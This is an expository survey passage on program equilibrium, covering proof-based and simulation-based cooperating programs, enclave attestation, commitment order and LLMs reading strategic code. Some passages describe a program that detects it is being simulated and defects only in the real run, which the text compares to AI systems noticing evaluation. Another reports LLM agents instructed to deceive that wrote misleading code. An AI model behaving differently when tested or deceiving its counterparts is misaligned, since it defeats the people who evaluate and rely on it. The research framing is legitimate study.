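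Jin and colleagues warn strongly against presenting the result as a proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter caught 54% of unsafe examples, and 59% of those it flagged were unsafe. The fact-checking filter caught 81% of false statements. The filter's code must be public for users to check the measurement, so a dishonest developer can search it for ways to get inputs past the filter. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run its own commands inside the enclave. To reduce this danger, Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts at this stage and nothing executable.

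Suppose Alice used such a system in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a filter that catches her private agent's attempts to defect with probability $r$ and substitutes cooperation. Bob knows the filter is running and cooperates. If Alice installs an agent that always tries to defect, her average payoff is $3r + 5(1-r)$, which is more than 3 unless the filter never fails. With a catch rate of 54%, borrowed from the content filter purely for illustration, she would get 3.92. Because the filter only blocks defection, a caught attempt still earns her the 3 she would get by cooperating, so she loses nothing by trying.

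The incentive changes if the wrapper reports each attempt it catches and Bob's program responds by defecting. Alice then gets at most $r + 5(1-r)$, which is less than the 3 she gets from honest cooperation if the filter catches more than half of all attempts. At 54% she would get at most 2.84. This assumes she hasn't practised against the filter. If she uses its published code to find a way past it and brings the catch rate below one half, defecting is again better for her than cooperating, and the quote is still valid.

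## Programs that prove things about or simulate their counterpart

An identity test, whether it compares texts or hashes, ignores what the counterpart's program would do. One player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria extremely fragile for this reason.

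Looser comparisons of text are easy to abuse. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament for programs that read each other's code. Several entries checked whether the counterpart's code contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program included the words these entries looked for and defected anyway.

Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the counterpart does, regardless of how its code is written. Some of these programs search for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate, and others run its code to find out. Oesterheld concedes that this robustness to differences in code is still an intuitive idea, less exactly defined than Nash equilibrium.

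### Cooperation by proof

The best-known program of the first kind has a limit $k$ on the length of the proofs it considers:

```
search all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that
    the counterpart's program cooperates with this one
IF there is one THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

This program is known as DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to unpublished work by Slepnev.

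If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only after proving that its counterpart cooperates. In the running example, a player who faces it can get 3 by provably cooperating and otherwise gets at most 1. So if two copies cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium.

The two copies do cooperate, though proving it requires Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Alice's copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that Bob's copy will, and Bob's copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that Alice's will, so one might expect both searches to fail. A variant of the program avoids the need for the theorem by looking for a proof of "if I cooperate, the counterpart cooperates". For two copies, the two halves of this statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial.

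Write $\Box_k \varphi$ for the statement that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement about the number $k$, and suppose the proof system can prove, for all large $k$ at once, that

$$\Box_k\, \varphi[k] \rightarrow \varphi[k].$$

Then for every $k$ above some threshold, $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. In other words, if it is provable that a statement is true whenever it has a short proof, then the statement has a short proof. Two copies of the program cooperate for the following reasons.

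1. Let $\varphi[k]$ be the statement "the program with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy".
2. Suppose $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. The program goes through all proofs of that length, so it finds this one and cooperates. Hence $\varphi[k]$ is true.
3. Step 2 uses only the program's code and elementary reasoning, so the proof system can carry it out too. It therefore proves $\Box_k\, \varphi[k] \rightarrow \varphi[k]$.
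4. By the theorem, $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols once $k$ is large enough.
5. Both copies find such a proof and cooperate, and each player gets 3.

Step 4 is the surprising one. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself, much as a program can contain a template of its own text. Logicians construct $\psi$ to be equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". Ignoring the length limits, suppose that $\psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $\psi$ has one. Combined with $\psi$, this yields a proof of $\varphi$, and by assumption, if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true. This establishes "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$", which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $\psi$ has a proof, and $\varphi$ follows.

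When proofs have a length limit, every step counts toward it. But writing down $k$ takes only about $\log k$ symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that the system can confirm a proof of length $\ell$ with a proof whose length is polynomial in $\ell$. The whole argument therefore grows much more slowly than $k$ and fits within the limit once $k$ is large enough.

The five-step argument does not depend on the payoffs, so it also works with the two actions swapped. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect looks trusting, but two copies of it will prove that they both defect, and will therefore defect. The programmer has to make the program search for a proof of the outcome the players want.

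Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when the original program meets this mirror image, a question that earlier work had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives a valid proof of the same length about the swapped programs. A program and its mirror image must therefore play opposite actions against each other. The original program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates.

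Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Earlier work had only listed properties that the proof system should have. They chose a specific system, the standard axioms for whole numbers plus two symbols for the actions, and derived bounded self-cooperation in it without further assumptions. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and AI models wrote most of it over two months.

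The theorem guarantees cooperation above some value of $k$ but doesn't specify that value. The search is finite but far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs do instead of running the searches. A program may also be unable to cooperate with a counterpart that cooperates only because its own search, with the same limit $k$, finds nothing. To cooperate, the program needs a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the counterpart's search fails. Whether one exists depends on an open problem about how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction.

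A more basic difficulty with real software is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out. In the interview, Oesterheld shares this doubt, and Filan suggests reading the theory as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, which may or may not amount to proofs.

### Cooperation by simulation

The obvious alternative to proving what the counterpart will do is to run its program and copy the result. If both players submit such a program, though, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a small random chance of stopping:

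```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the counterpart's program against this one
           and copy its action
```

When two copies of the program play each other, each level of simulation ends the chain with probability $\varepsilon$, so the chain eventually ends. The last copy cooperates without running a simulation, and each copy above it repeats the move of the copy it simulated, so both real programs cooperate. The average number of simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or 9 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

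Suppose Bob submits this program and Alice submits "always defect". Bob's program cooperates only when it doesn't look, so Alice averages $1 + 4\varepsilon$, which is 1.4 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Occasional defection is more tempting. If Alice's program cooperates with probability $p$, Bob's cooperates with probability $q = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$, and her average payoff is

$$1 + 4q - p - pq.$$

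This curve is concave in $p$, and its slope at $p = 1$ is $1 - 3\varepsilon$. Always cooperating is therefore her best choice exactly when $\varepsilon$ is at most one third. In Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, and the limit is two thirds.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The random cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later round. Other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move can be turned into programs in the same way, and each program is as exploitable as the strategy it came from.

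Oesterheld proved that the simulating program and the proof-seeking program cooperate with each other. If the proof-seeking program cooperates, the simulating program will too, either at random or by copying it. The proof system can derive this from the code. Löb's theorem then implies, as before, that the system can prove the simulating program cooperates, so the proof-seeking program cooperates too. The clique program does not cooperate with either of them.

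Both programs also cooperate with a counterpart that cooperates unconditionally, so they get a payoff of 3 when they could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, a more elaborate proof-based program, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the counterpart would defect against a defector. This is harder to do by simulation, because checking the counterpart's response to two different programs requires two simulations, each of which can start two more, and so on.

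### More players, more simulations

The same branching appears with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability $1-\varepsilon$, every simulation starts almost two new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the process ends with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is one in nine.

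Their solution is to coordinate when the programs stop. Every player's program receives the same sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ of random numbers between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows.

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. Call this count $T$.
2. If $T = 0$, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise it simulates every program, itself included, on shortened versions of the sequence with between 1 and $T$ numbers missing from the front. A simulated program counts a smaller $T$, so the simulations come to an end.
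4. It treats the simulated moves as the history of a repeated game and responds to that history.

A simulated program can't determine how many numbers the simulator removed, just as a player in a repeated game with a random ending can't determine whether the current round is the last. The simulations multiply quickly, and for small $\varepsilon$ the expected running time is infinite. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so if the program stores and reuses each result, the expected time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$.

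With a shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem in which programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. More payoffs are feasible here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the players can use the shared sequence to coordinate their random choices.

Without a shared sequence, the theorem fails. In their example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does. No pirate can guarantee a payoff above 9 against the other two, so the folk theorem allows full cooperation.

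If each program has only its own private random numbers, the first pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same across all the simulations that any one counterpart runs. Each of the other two programs then independently has a 1/4 chance of seeing no defection. Hiring lawyers works only if both do it, which happens with probability at most 9/16. The first pirate averages 10.75 if the others respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by running off as well. Both are more than the 10 it gets from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that use the others only by simulating them can sustain full cooperation in this game, provided they can't punish a deviation by refusing to halt.

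The theorem holds without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The payoffs in the running example can't be split this way, since $3 + 1$ differs from $5 + 0$. But the simple simulating program is enough when there are two players and the goal is mutual cooperation.

Extra simulations can sometimes replace shared random numbers. In another example, Alice can keep \$3 or send it to Bob, which doubles it. Bob can then keep all \$6 or return \$4. Suppose Bob's program keeps everything with probability $q$, and Alice's program sends the money only if a simulation of Bob's program returns \$4. Bob averages $(1-q)(2+4q)$ dollars, which peaks at \$2.25 when $q = 1/4$, so he gains by sometimes keeping everything. If Alice's program instead runs two simulations with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both return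 \$4, Bob averages $(1-q)^2(2+4q)$ dollars, which is never more than the \$2 he gets by always returning \$4. To do this, Alice's program must be able to run Bob's more than once and choose the random numbers each time.

### What attested programs can supply

The three methods place different demands on the information that passes between the players.

| | Proof search | Simulate and copy | Cooper and colleagues' programs |
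|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart's full program | Yes, in a form that allows proofs | Yes, but only to run it | Yes, but only to run it |
| Chosen inputs in a test run | No test run | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen random numbers in a test run | No test run | No, fresh ones will do | Yes |
| A random sequence common to all players | No | No | Yes, for the full folk theorem |

A quote contains only a hash, but Alice can also send her program, and Bob's enclave can rebuild it and check that its hash matches the one in the quote. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts program games to neural policies and assumes full access to the counterpart's parameters. Bob's enclave could check those parameters against a hash in the same way.

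Alice may not want Bob to read her code. With simulation, Bob's program can judge hers by its behavior without revealing it to Bob. Bob's enclave first proves what program it is running, and Alice checks that this program doesn't leak what it receives. She can then encrypt her program so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave runs the simulations and outputs only a move. Her code stays secret only if the enclave's isolation holds.

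Some of an enclave's data can't be copied along with its code. An enclave can create a key after it starts, or store data in sealed form, encrypted so that only the same program on the same processor can read it, and the measurement covers neither the key nor the sealed data. If Alice's program uses sealed data to choose its move, Bob's copy lacks that data, so simulating it reveals little about the real move. Proofs work better here, because one can sometimes prove that a program cooperates whatever the missing data contain.

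The theory treats random numbers as an input that a simulator can set to any value, but an enclave usually gets them from a processor instruction. This doesn't affect Oesterheld's program, which needs only a test run with the same probabilities as the real one. Cooper and colleagues' programs need to control the random numbers in the simulation, so Bob's enclave would have to run Alice's program in an emulator (software that imitates a processor) and supply the numbers whenever the program asks for them. A simpler option is for both authors to write programs that take all their random numbers as an argument.

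### Can a program detect that it is in a simulation?

In the theory, a program receives the same kind of input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't tell which it is in. Attestation gives it a way to find out. Suppose Alice submits this program:

```
ask the processor for a quote over a new random number
IF the quote is genuine and has this program's measurement
    THEN defect
ELSE cooperate
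```

In the real run, Alice's processor signs a correct quote and her program defects. When Bob's enclave simulates her program, the processor underneath signs only the measurement of Bob's own program, so the simulated program's check of the quote fails and it cooperates. Bob's program copies this cooperation every time. Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0, which is less than Bob would get against an open defector.

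Duclaux and colleagues argue that testing deters a deviation only if a program can't distinguish the test inputs from the real ones. They see the same worry in AI systems that notice when someone is evaluating them. If Bob's program learns about Alice's only through simulations, the program above gives her an undetectable deviation. By Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, mutual defection is then the only pure equilibrium outcome.

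Bob could respond by replaying a genuine quote that Alice sent earlier. His enclave chooses the simulated random numbers, so it could pick the one that appears in that quote. Alice can prevent this by having her program test itself with quotes in a format that it never sends out. Bob could also load her program into a real enclave on his own processor, where the quote would be genuine and the program would show its true behavior. But Alice could make the program defect only where it finds a certain sealed key or, if the quote identifies the chip, only on her own chip.

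The more natural reply is that Bob can see the trick. His enclave has Alice's code, and the measurement shows that the real run uses the same code. Anyone reading it would see the line that asks for a quote and chooses a move accordingly, and would reject the program. This reply works for a short program like the one above, but it is much less convincing for a large one, where the check might be deep in the code and affect the move indirectly. No general procedure can decide whether a program's output depends on a given input. And if Bob has to understand Alice's code before he can trust a simulation of it, simulation loses its main advantage over proof.

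Cooper and colleagues solved a similar problem with private random numbers. If a simulated program reads its private numbers at all, their simulator replaces its move with a special marker, which the other programs can punish, whether or not the move depends on those numbers. The same rule would work for quotes. Bob's emulator could count any request for a quote, a sealed key or a hardware random number as a defection.

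The rule would also reject honest programs if it were applied to whole programs, since every attested program has to request quotes to identify itself. Even without the rule, simulation can make honest programs defect. Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs both defect against a counterpart without a valid quote. Bob's enclave simulates Alice's program, which simulates Bob's, which sends a new challenge to a simulated Alice. No valid quote comes back, so the simulated copy of Bob's program defects. This makes the simulated copy of Alice's program defect, which in turn makes Bob's program defect in the real game.

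Splitting each program in two solves both problems. An outer program handles the quotes, the encryption and the exchange of code. An inner program chooses the move, and its only inputs are the counterpart's inner program and a list of random numbers. Simulations run only the inner programs, under the strict rule. The outer program must not pass anything else to the inner one or change the move it chooses. The easiest way to guarantee this is for both players to use the same outer program and compare its hash.

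The players therefore still need an identity test, but only for the outer program, which must match exactly and can be short and standard. Each player can write and revise their inner program independently, and a difference of one space there no longer prevents cooperation. As with an interpreter and its file, the quote has to include a separate hash of the inner program. Small differences between a simulated run and a real one, such as time of day or processor speed, can also cause mismatches.

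A program that searches for proofs is harder to fool in this way, because it reasons about the real run instead of simulating it. Its proof can assume that the processor returns a genuine quote, and under that assumption Alice's program clearly defects. However, someone has to describe the processor's behavior in the language of the proof system.

### Making a shared random sequence

Two enclaves can create a common random sequence with tools they already have. The key exchange in the protocol of Pass and colleagues gives them both the same secret key, which neither host can read. Each enclave can then feed this key to a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long sequence that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a truly random sequence.

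The programs can read this sequence in blocks of bits. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/8, they read three bits at a time and treat a block of three zeros as a number below $\varepsilon$. Alice's and Bob's programs find the first such block in the same place, so they agree on $T$ without exchanging another message.

The inner programs should receive the numbers but not the key, which stays in the outer program under the split described above. In a simulation, an inner program gets a sequence with the first few numbers missing. If it had the key, it could regenerate the full sequence, detect the missing numbers and so determine that it was in a simulation.

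For three or more players, each enclave can draw a random string and send it to the others over encrypted channels. Each enclave then XORs all the strings, and the result is random as long as one of them is. Everyone can check in the outer program's source that each enclave draws its string before reading the others. This doesn't guarantee fairness, because a host can still cut off the exchange.

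### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Proof search is impractical to run, and simulation requires a counterpart that behaves the same in a test as in the real interaction. A program could instead ask a language model to read the counterpart's code and predict what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well such models read strategic code and what kinds of programs they write.

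The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. A model was given a strategy's Python code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the correct answer. They removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and in the hardest version they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

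The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% with the strategies' names disguised and 84.2% with all names replaced. Asking models to reason step by step greatly improved their accuracy. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

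Accuracy around this level could support cooperation if the mistakes were accidental. Suppose Bob's program cooperates when a model predicts that Alice's will, and the model is wrong 12% of the time whether Alice's program cooperates or defects. Alice averages $3 \times 0.88 = 2.64$ by cooperating and $1 + 4 \times 0.12 = 1.48$ by defecting. But Alice can choose her program with the model in mind. If she finds a defecting program that the model wrongly predicts will cooperate more than 41% of the time, defection gives her a higher average. The strategies in the test came from a library and were not written to mislead a reader.

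In the writing experiments, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played 10 rounds of the base game, and then each agent could read the other's code and the record of play and write a new program. They did this 10 times, and the researchers repeated the experiment 10 times for each pairing. One base game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of their own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

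Some agents had instructions only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and others to use deception where it helped. According to another language model that classified the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency. However, they did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defensive programs and lost only a moderate amount to the other types.

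Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced how much each program used the counterpart's code while running. This use was highest in the first programs and then dropped sharply. The agents still reacted to each other when they wrote new programs, and the classifier judged only 9.9% of later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves relied mostly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs grew simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

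The payoffs were also used in a model of evolution in which successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over regardless of the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they first appear, because each program played 10 rounds and could punish a defection in the next round without reading any code. The agents increasingly did this. In a single-round game, tit for tat has no earlier move to copy, so cooperation depends entirely on what the program can find out about its counterpart. The experiments also guaranteed that the code each agent read was the code its opponent had run.

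## Simultaneous submission and the order of a handshake

Tennenholtz's players choose their programs simultaneously, which in game theory means that neither sees the other's program before choosing. Alice may submit hers on Monday and Bob his on Friday, as long as Bob learns nothing about Alice's program in between. The programs read each other only after both players have submitted them and can no longer change them.

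Simultaneous submission is easy to arrange on the shared computer but not between two machines, because they have to exchange messages and one message arrives first.

### Whoever attests first

Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation as a one-way procedure in which one machine produces evidence and another relies on it. A machine can take both roles, so mutual attestation consists of two one-way procedures, which the protocol has to put in some order.

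*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such order. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. In this draft, the client first sends a greeting that lists the kinds of attestation it supports. The server answers with its own quote, and the client sends a quote only after that.

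Suppose Alice's machine is the server and Bob's is the client. When Alice's quote arrives, Bob's machine has committed to a key for this connection and to some formats, but not to a program. If Bob's host handles the handshake outside the enclave, which the draft allows, it can read Alice's measurement and then decide which enclave to launch. If the handshake runs inside the enclave, Bob can drop the connection and reconnect with a different enclave. A different protocol could reverse the roles. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) moves attestation to after the handshake, where either side can request it, but one side still goes first. The paper notes that a server can hold back its evidence until the client has authenticated itself.

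Bob profits from choosing last when Alice's program ignores its counterpart. If she shows him "always cooperate", he launches "always defect" and gets 5. But if she shows him the clique program, his best reply is the clique program, just as if he had chosen blind. Alice gains from the order because she can foresee that Bob will choose the best reply to whatever she shows him, so she can look for a program whose best reply suits her better than the clique program's does.

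For this she needs Bob to know what her program does, and he can learn that from a measurement only if he already knows the program. She will therefore be happy to send him the source code.

### Commitments in sequence

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this situation for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that everyone can read and nobody can alter. It represents a game as a tree, with a branch for each move. A contract cuts the tree by removing some, but never all, of the moves its owner could make later. Choosing a contract becomes an extra move at the top, with one branch for every possible cut, and the players reason backwards from the ends of this larger tree. The model leaves out randomisation and assumes that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes.

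If one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits to a strategy before its rival responds. The player who commits first is the leader and the other is the follower.

If both players have contracts, one after the other, the leader's contract can refer to the follower's. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that this gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule that assigns a response to everything the follower might do, instead of committing to a single action. The follower chooses knowing the rule, and the rule then determines the leader's action. An attested program that checks its counterpart's measurement before acting is a rule of this kind.

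The leader gains because a contract can carry out a threat that its owner would not. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an example. One player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would start the war over it. If the second player can install a program that starts the war unless the coin is handed over, the first player hands it over and the program never has to start the war.

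More generally, the leader can bring about an outcome $x$ if some other outcome $y$ is within reach with

$$y_F < x_F,$$

where $y_F$ and $x_F$ are the follower's payoffs. The leader's program plays towards $x$ if the follower goes along and towards $y$ otherwise. The leader then picks the best $x$ on the list. Going first can't hurt in this model, since a leader can always submit an empty contract that rules nothing out.

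When there are two contracts and every move in the game is visible, finding the leader's best contract takes time proportional to the size of the game tree times the number of its endpoints. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no practical method is likely to exist for all such games. This difficulty doesn't arise for a leader facing one follower in a small game.

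### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a leader

Suppose first that Alice can commit only to an action. Bob's best reply is to defect whatever she picks, so she defects too and each gets 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes more generally that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma but an unconditional one is not.

Now suppose Alice commits to a program that reads Bob's, and all programs output definite actions. She would most like to defect while Bob cooperates, which gives her 5 and him 0. She can't bring this about, because Bob can always get at least 1 by defecting. The best outcome she can achieve as leader is therefore mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each and which a clique program achieves.

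Moving in order even helps somewhat here. When the players choose simultaneously, mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, and two players can get stuck in it. A leader who knows that the follower will respond sensibly has no reason to accept a payoff of 1 when the clique program yields 3.

Randomisation changes this. Suppose Alice's program cooperates with probability $q$ if Bob's program always cooperates with it, and defects against everything else. If Bob goes along, he averages $3q$ and Alice averages

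$$3q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 2q.$$

If he doesn't go along, he gets at most 1, so going along is better for him whenever $q$ is above one third. Alice wants $q$ as small as possible. With $q = 0.34$, she averages 4.32 and he averages 1.02.

Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, derived this kind of offer as a model of exploitative leadership. In their account, the leader resolves the dilemma for both players and takes a larger share in return. The pair does worse than under equal cooperation, with a total of 5.34 instead of 6. To explain why the leader would keep the promise to cooperate 34% of the time, they suggest repeated play or a loss of prestige. Attestation adds another reason, because the program is already running, but its host must also be unable to rerun it until the random choice comes out as "defect". The leader has less reason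 to cheat than an equal partner has, because certain defection would raise the leader's payoff only from 4.32 to 5, but an equal partner's from 3 to 5.

The outcome lies at the far end of the range that the folk theorem allows, where the favored player's maximum is about 4.33. To reach it exactly, Alice would have to set $q$ to one third, which would leave Bob indifferent between accepting and refusing. Theorists often assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader wants, but *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all ordinary Stackelberg games, if the best commitment is randomised, a small change in how the follower responds can upset it. Offering 0.34 instead of one third lowers Alice's payoff by about 0.01 and makes Bob strictly better off accepting.

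Alice's program also has to recognise when Bob's program will always cooperate with it. No general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a leader can dictate one particular contract and check that the follower has deployed exactly that. With enclaves, Alice can do this by checking a measurement. She writes Bob's program, sends it to him along with her own, and has her program defect against any other measurement. Bob should insist that the dictated program cooperates only with the measurement Alice showed him, in case she replaces her enclave afterwards. The methods for letting two programs name each other make this possible.

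### Dividing ten units

The Prisoner's Dilemma limits what a leader can take, because Bob can always secure 1 for himself. Other games give him no such guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob each name an amount, and each gets the amount they named if the two add up to at most 10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If they choose simultaneously, every division of the 10 units is an equilibrium, including 5 each.

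If Alice commits first, she demands 9.99. Bob can then demand 0.01 and get it, or demand more and get nothing. Alice's program doesn't need to read Bob's, since a fixed demand is enough.

| What the leader commits to | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, an action | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, a program with definite outputs | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that randomises | 4.32 | 1.02 |
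| Division of 10 units, a demand | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With more players, a leader can turn the followers against a third party. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) gives an example in which several vendors along a boardwalk sell identical popsicles. A customer values a popsicle at 1 but loses some of that value, say 0.1, with each step. Competition then keeps the first vendor's price down to 0.1. If the vendors instead commit in sequence, the first threatens to undercut any vendor who refuses to charge an even higher price. The others give in, and the first vendor charges the full value of the popsicle.

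The vendors represent the participants who assemble blocks of transactions on a blockchain, and the customer represents someone who wants to exchange currency. Landis and Schwartzbach thought the attack was not yet practical, partly because blockchain programs can use only a limited set of instructions. An enclave runs ordinary processor code, so that limit doesn't apply to attested programs.

Anyone who understands these numbers will want to be the leader. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, cite experiments in which one learning agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expect deployed agents to compete for the leader's position, for instance by flooding the network to block other agents' commitments. This competition can hurt everyone. If Alice and Bob each fix a greedy program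 before hearing from the other, neither program meets the counterpart it requires. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both then get 1, and in the division game two demands of 9.99 leave both with nothing.

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether a leader keeps her advantage if the follower is slightly unsure what she has done. His example was firms that choose how much to produce, whose rivals rarely observe the choice perfectly. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) revisits the example and finds that the leader keeps nearly the whole advantage if the noise in the follower's observation is small enough. In remote attestation, a measurement that covers the entire program has almost no noise. But if the measurement omits a policy file that decides the leader's move, her commitment gives her no advantage.

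### Would the follower really accept?

Bob could announce in advance that he will launch "always defect" unless Alice shows him the clique program. If she believes him, her best choice is the clique program, and both get 3.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. Bob's strategy is now a plan that specifies a program for every program Alice might show him. Alice can't get more than 3 against his plan, and he can't get more than 3 against her clique program. The same construction works for every payoff in the folk theorem. Alice submits Tennenholtz's program, and Bob plans to submit it too if she does and to punish her otherwise, so either player is punished for deviating. Having the players move in sequence therefore removes none of the payoffs that Nash equilibria can support.

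If Alice ignores the announcement and shows Bob the greedy program anyway, he does better by abandoning his plan, because refusing gets him 1 and accepting gets him 1.02. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring every player's plan to be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. This narrows the range of payoffs to the leader's favorite. With definite outputs, each player gets 3. With randomisation, the leader gets about 4.33 and the follower gets 1, with the follower accepting despite being indifferent.

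Subgame perfection is the right standard if Bob is certain to act in his own interest. In the lopsided cases, he might not. By refusing 1.02, Bob gives up 0.02 and lowers Alice's payoff by 3.32. Babajanyan and colleagues argue that this difference makes followers more willing to punish an exploitative leader. A little pride, or concern for his reputation in later games, would be enough to make Bob refuse. A careful leader would offer him more. How much more depends on Bob, and the theory doesn't determine it.

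Several followers may be able to refuse together. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case on Ethereum, a large blockchain. Every 12 seconds one participant proposes a block of transactions and a committee votes on it. The voters earn part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes. That proposer can announce beforehand that it will include only votes against the current block. A voter who expects the others to comply loses money by refusing, and the proposer can gain about 170 euros on top of the normal reward for a block, an increase of 56%. But in the simplest version of the attack, there is also an equilibrium in which enough voters refuse and the attack fails. The paper describes another version in which the proposer controls several turns and no such equilibrium exists.

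### Games in which commitments change nothing

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding commitments, in any order, does not change its subgame-perfect payoffs. A game can be resilient to one commitment but not to two.

It is easy to tell whether a game is resilient to commitments when all players agree on the best outcome and would reach it anyway, because nobody has a use for threats. With more than two players, the general problem is NP-hard even for a single commitment, but there is an efficient method for two-player games where every move is visible. There is also a proof that a game resilient to some number of commitments is resilient to any smaller number. The result is not obvious, because an extra player with a commitment can sometimes protect a victim by threatening whoever threatens the victim. This protection fails if the extra player commits last, since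 the others have already settled what they will do.

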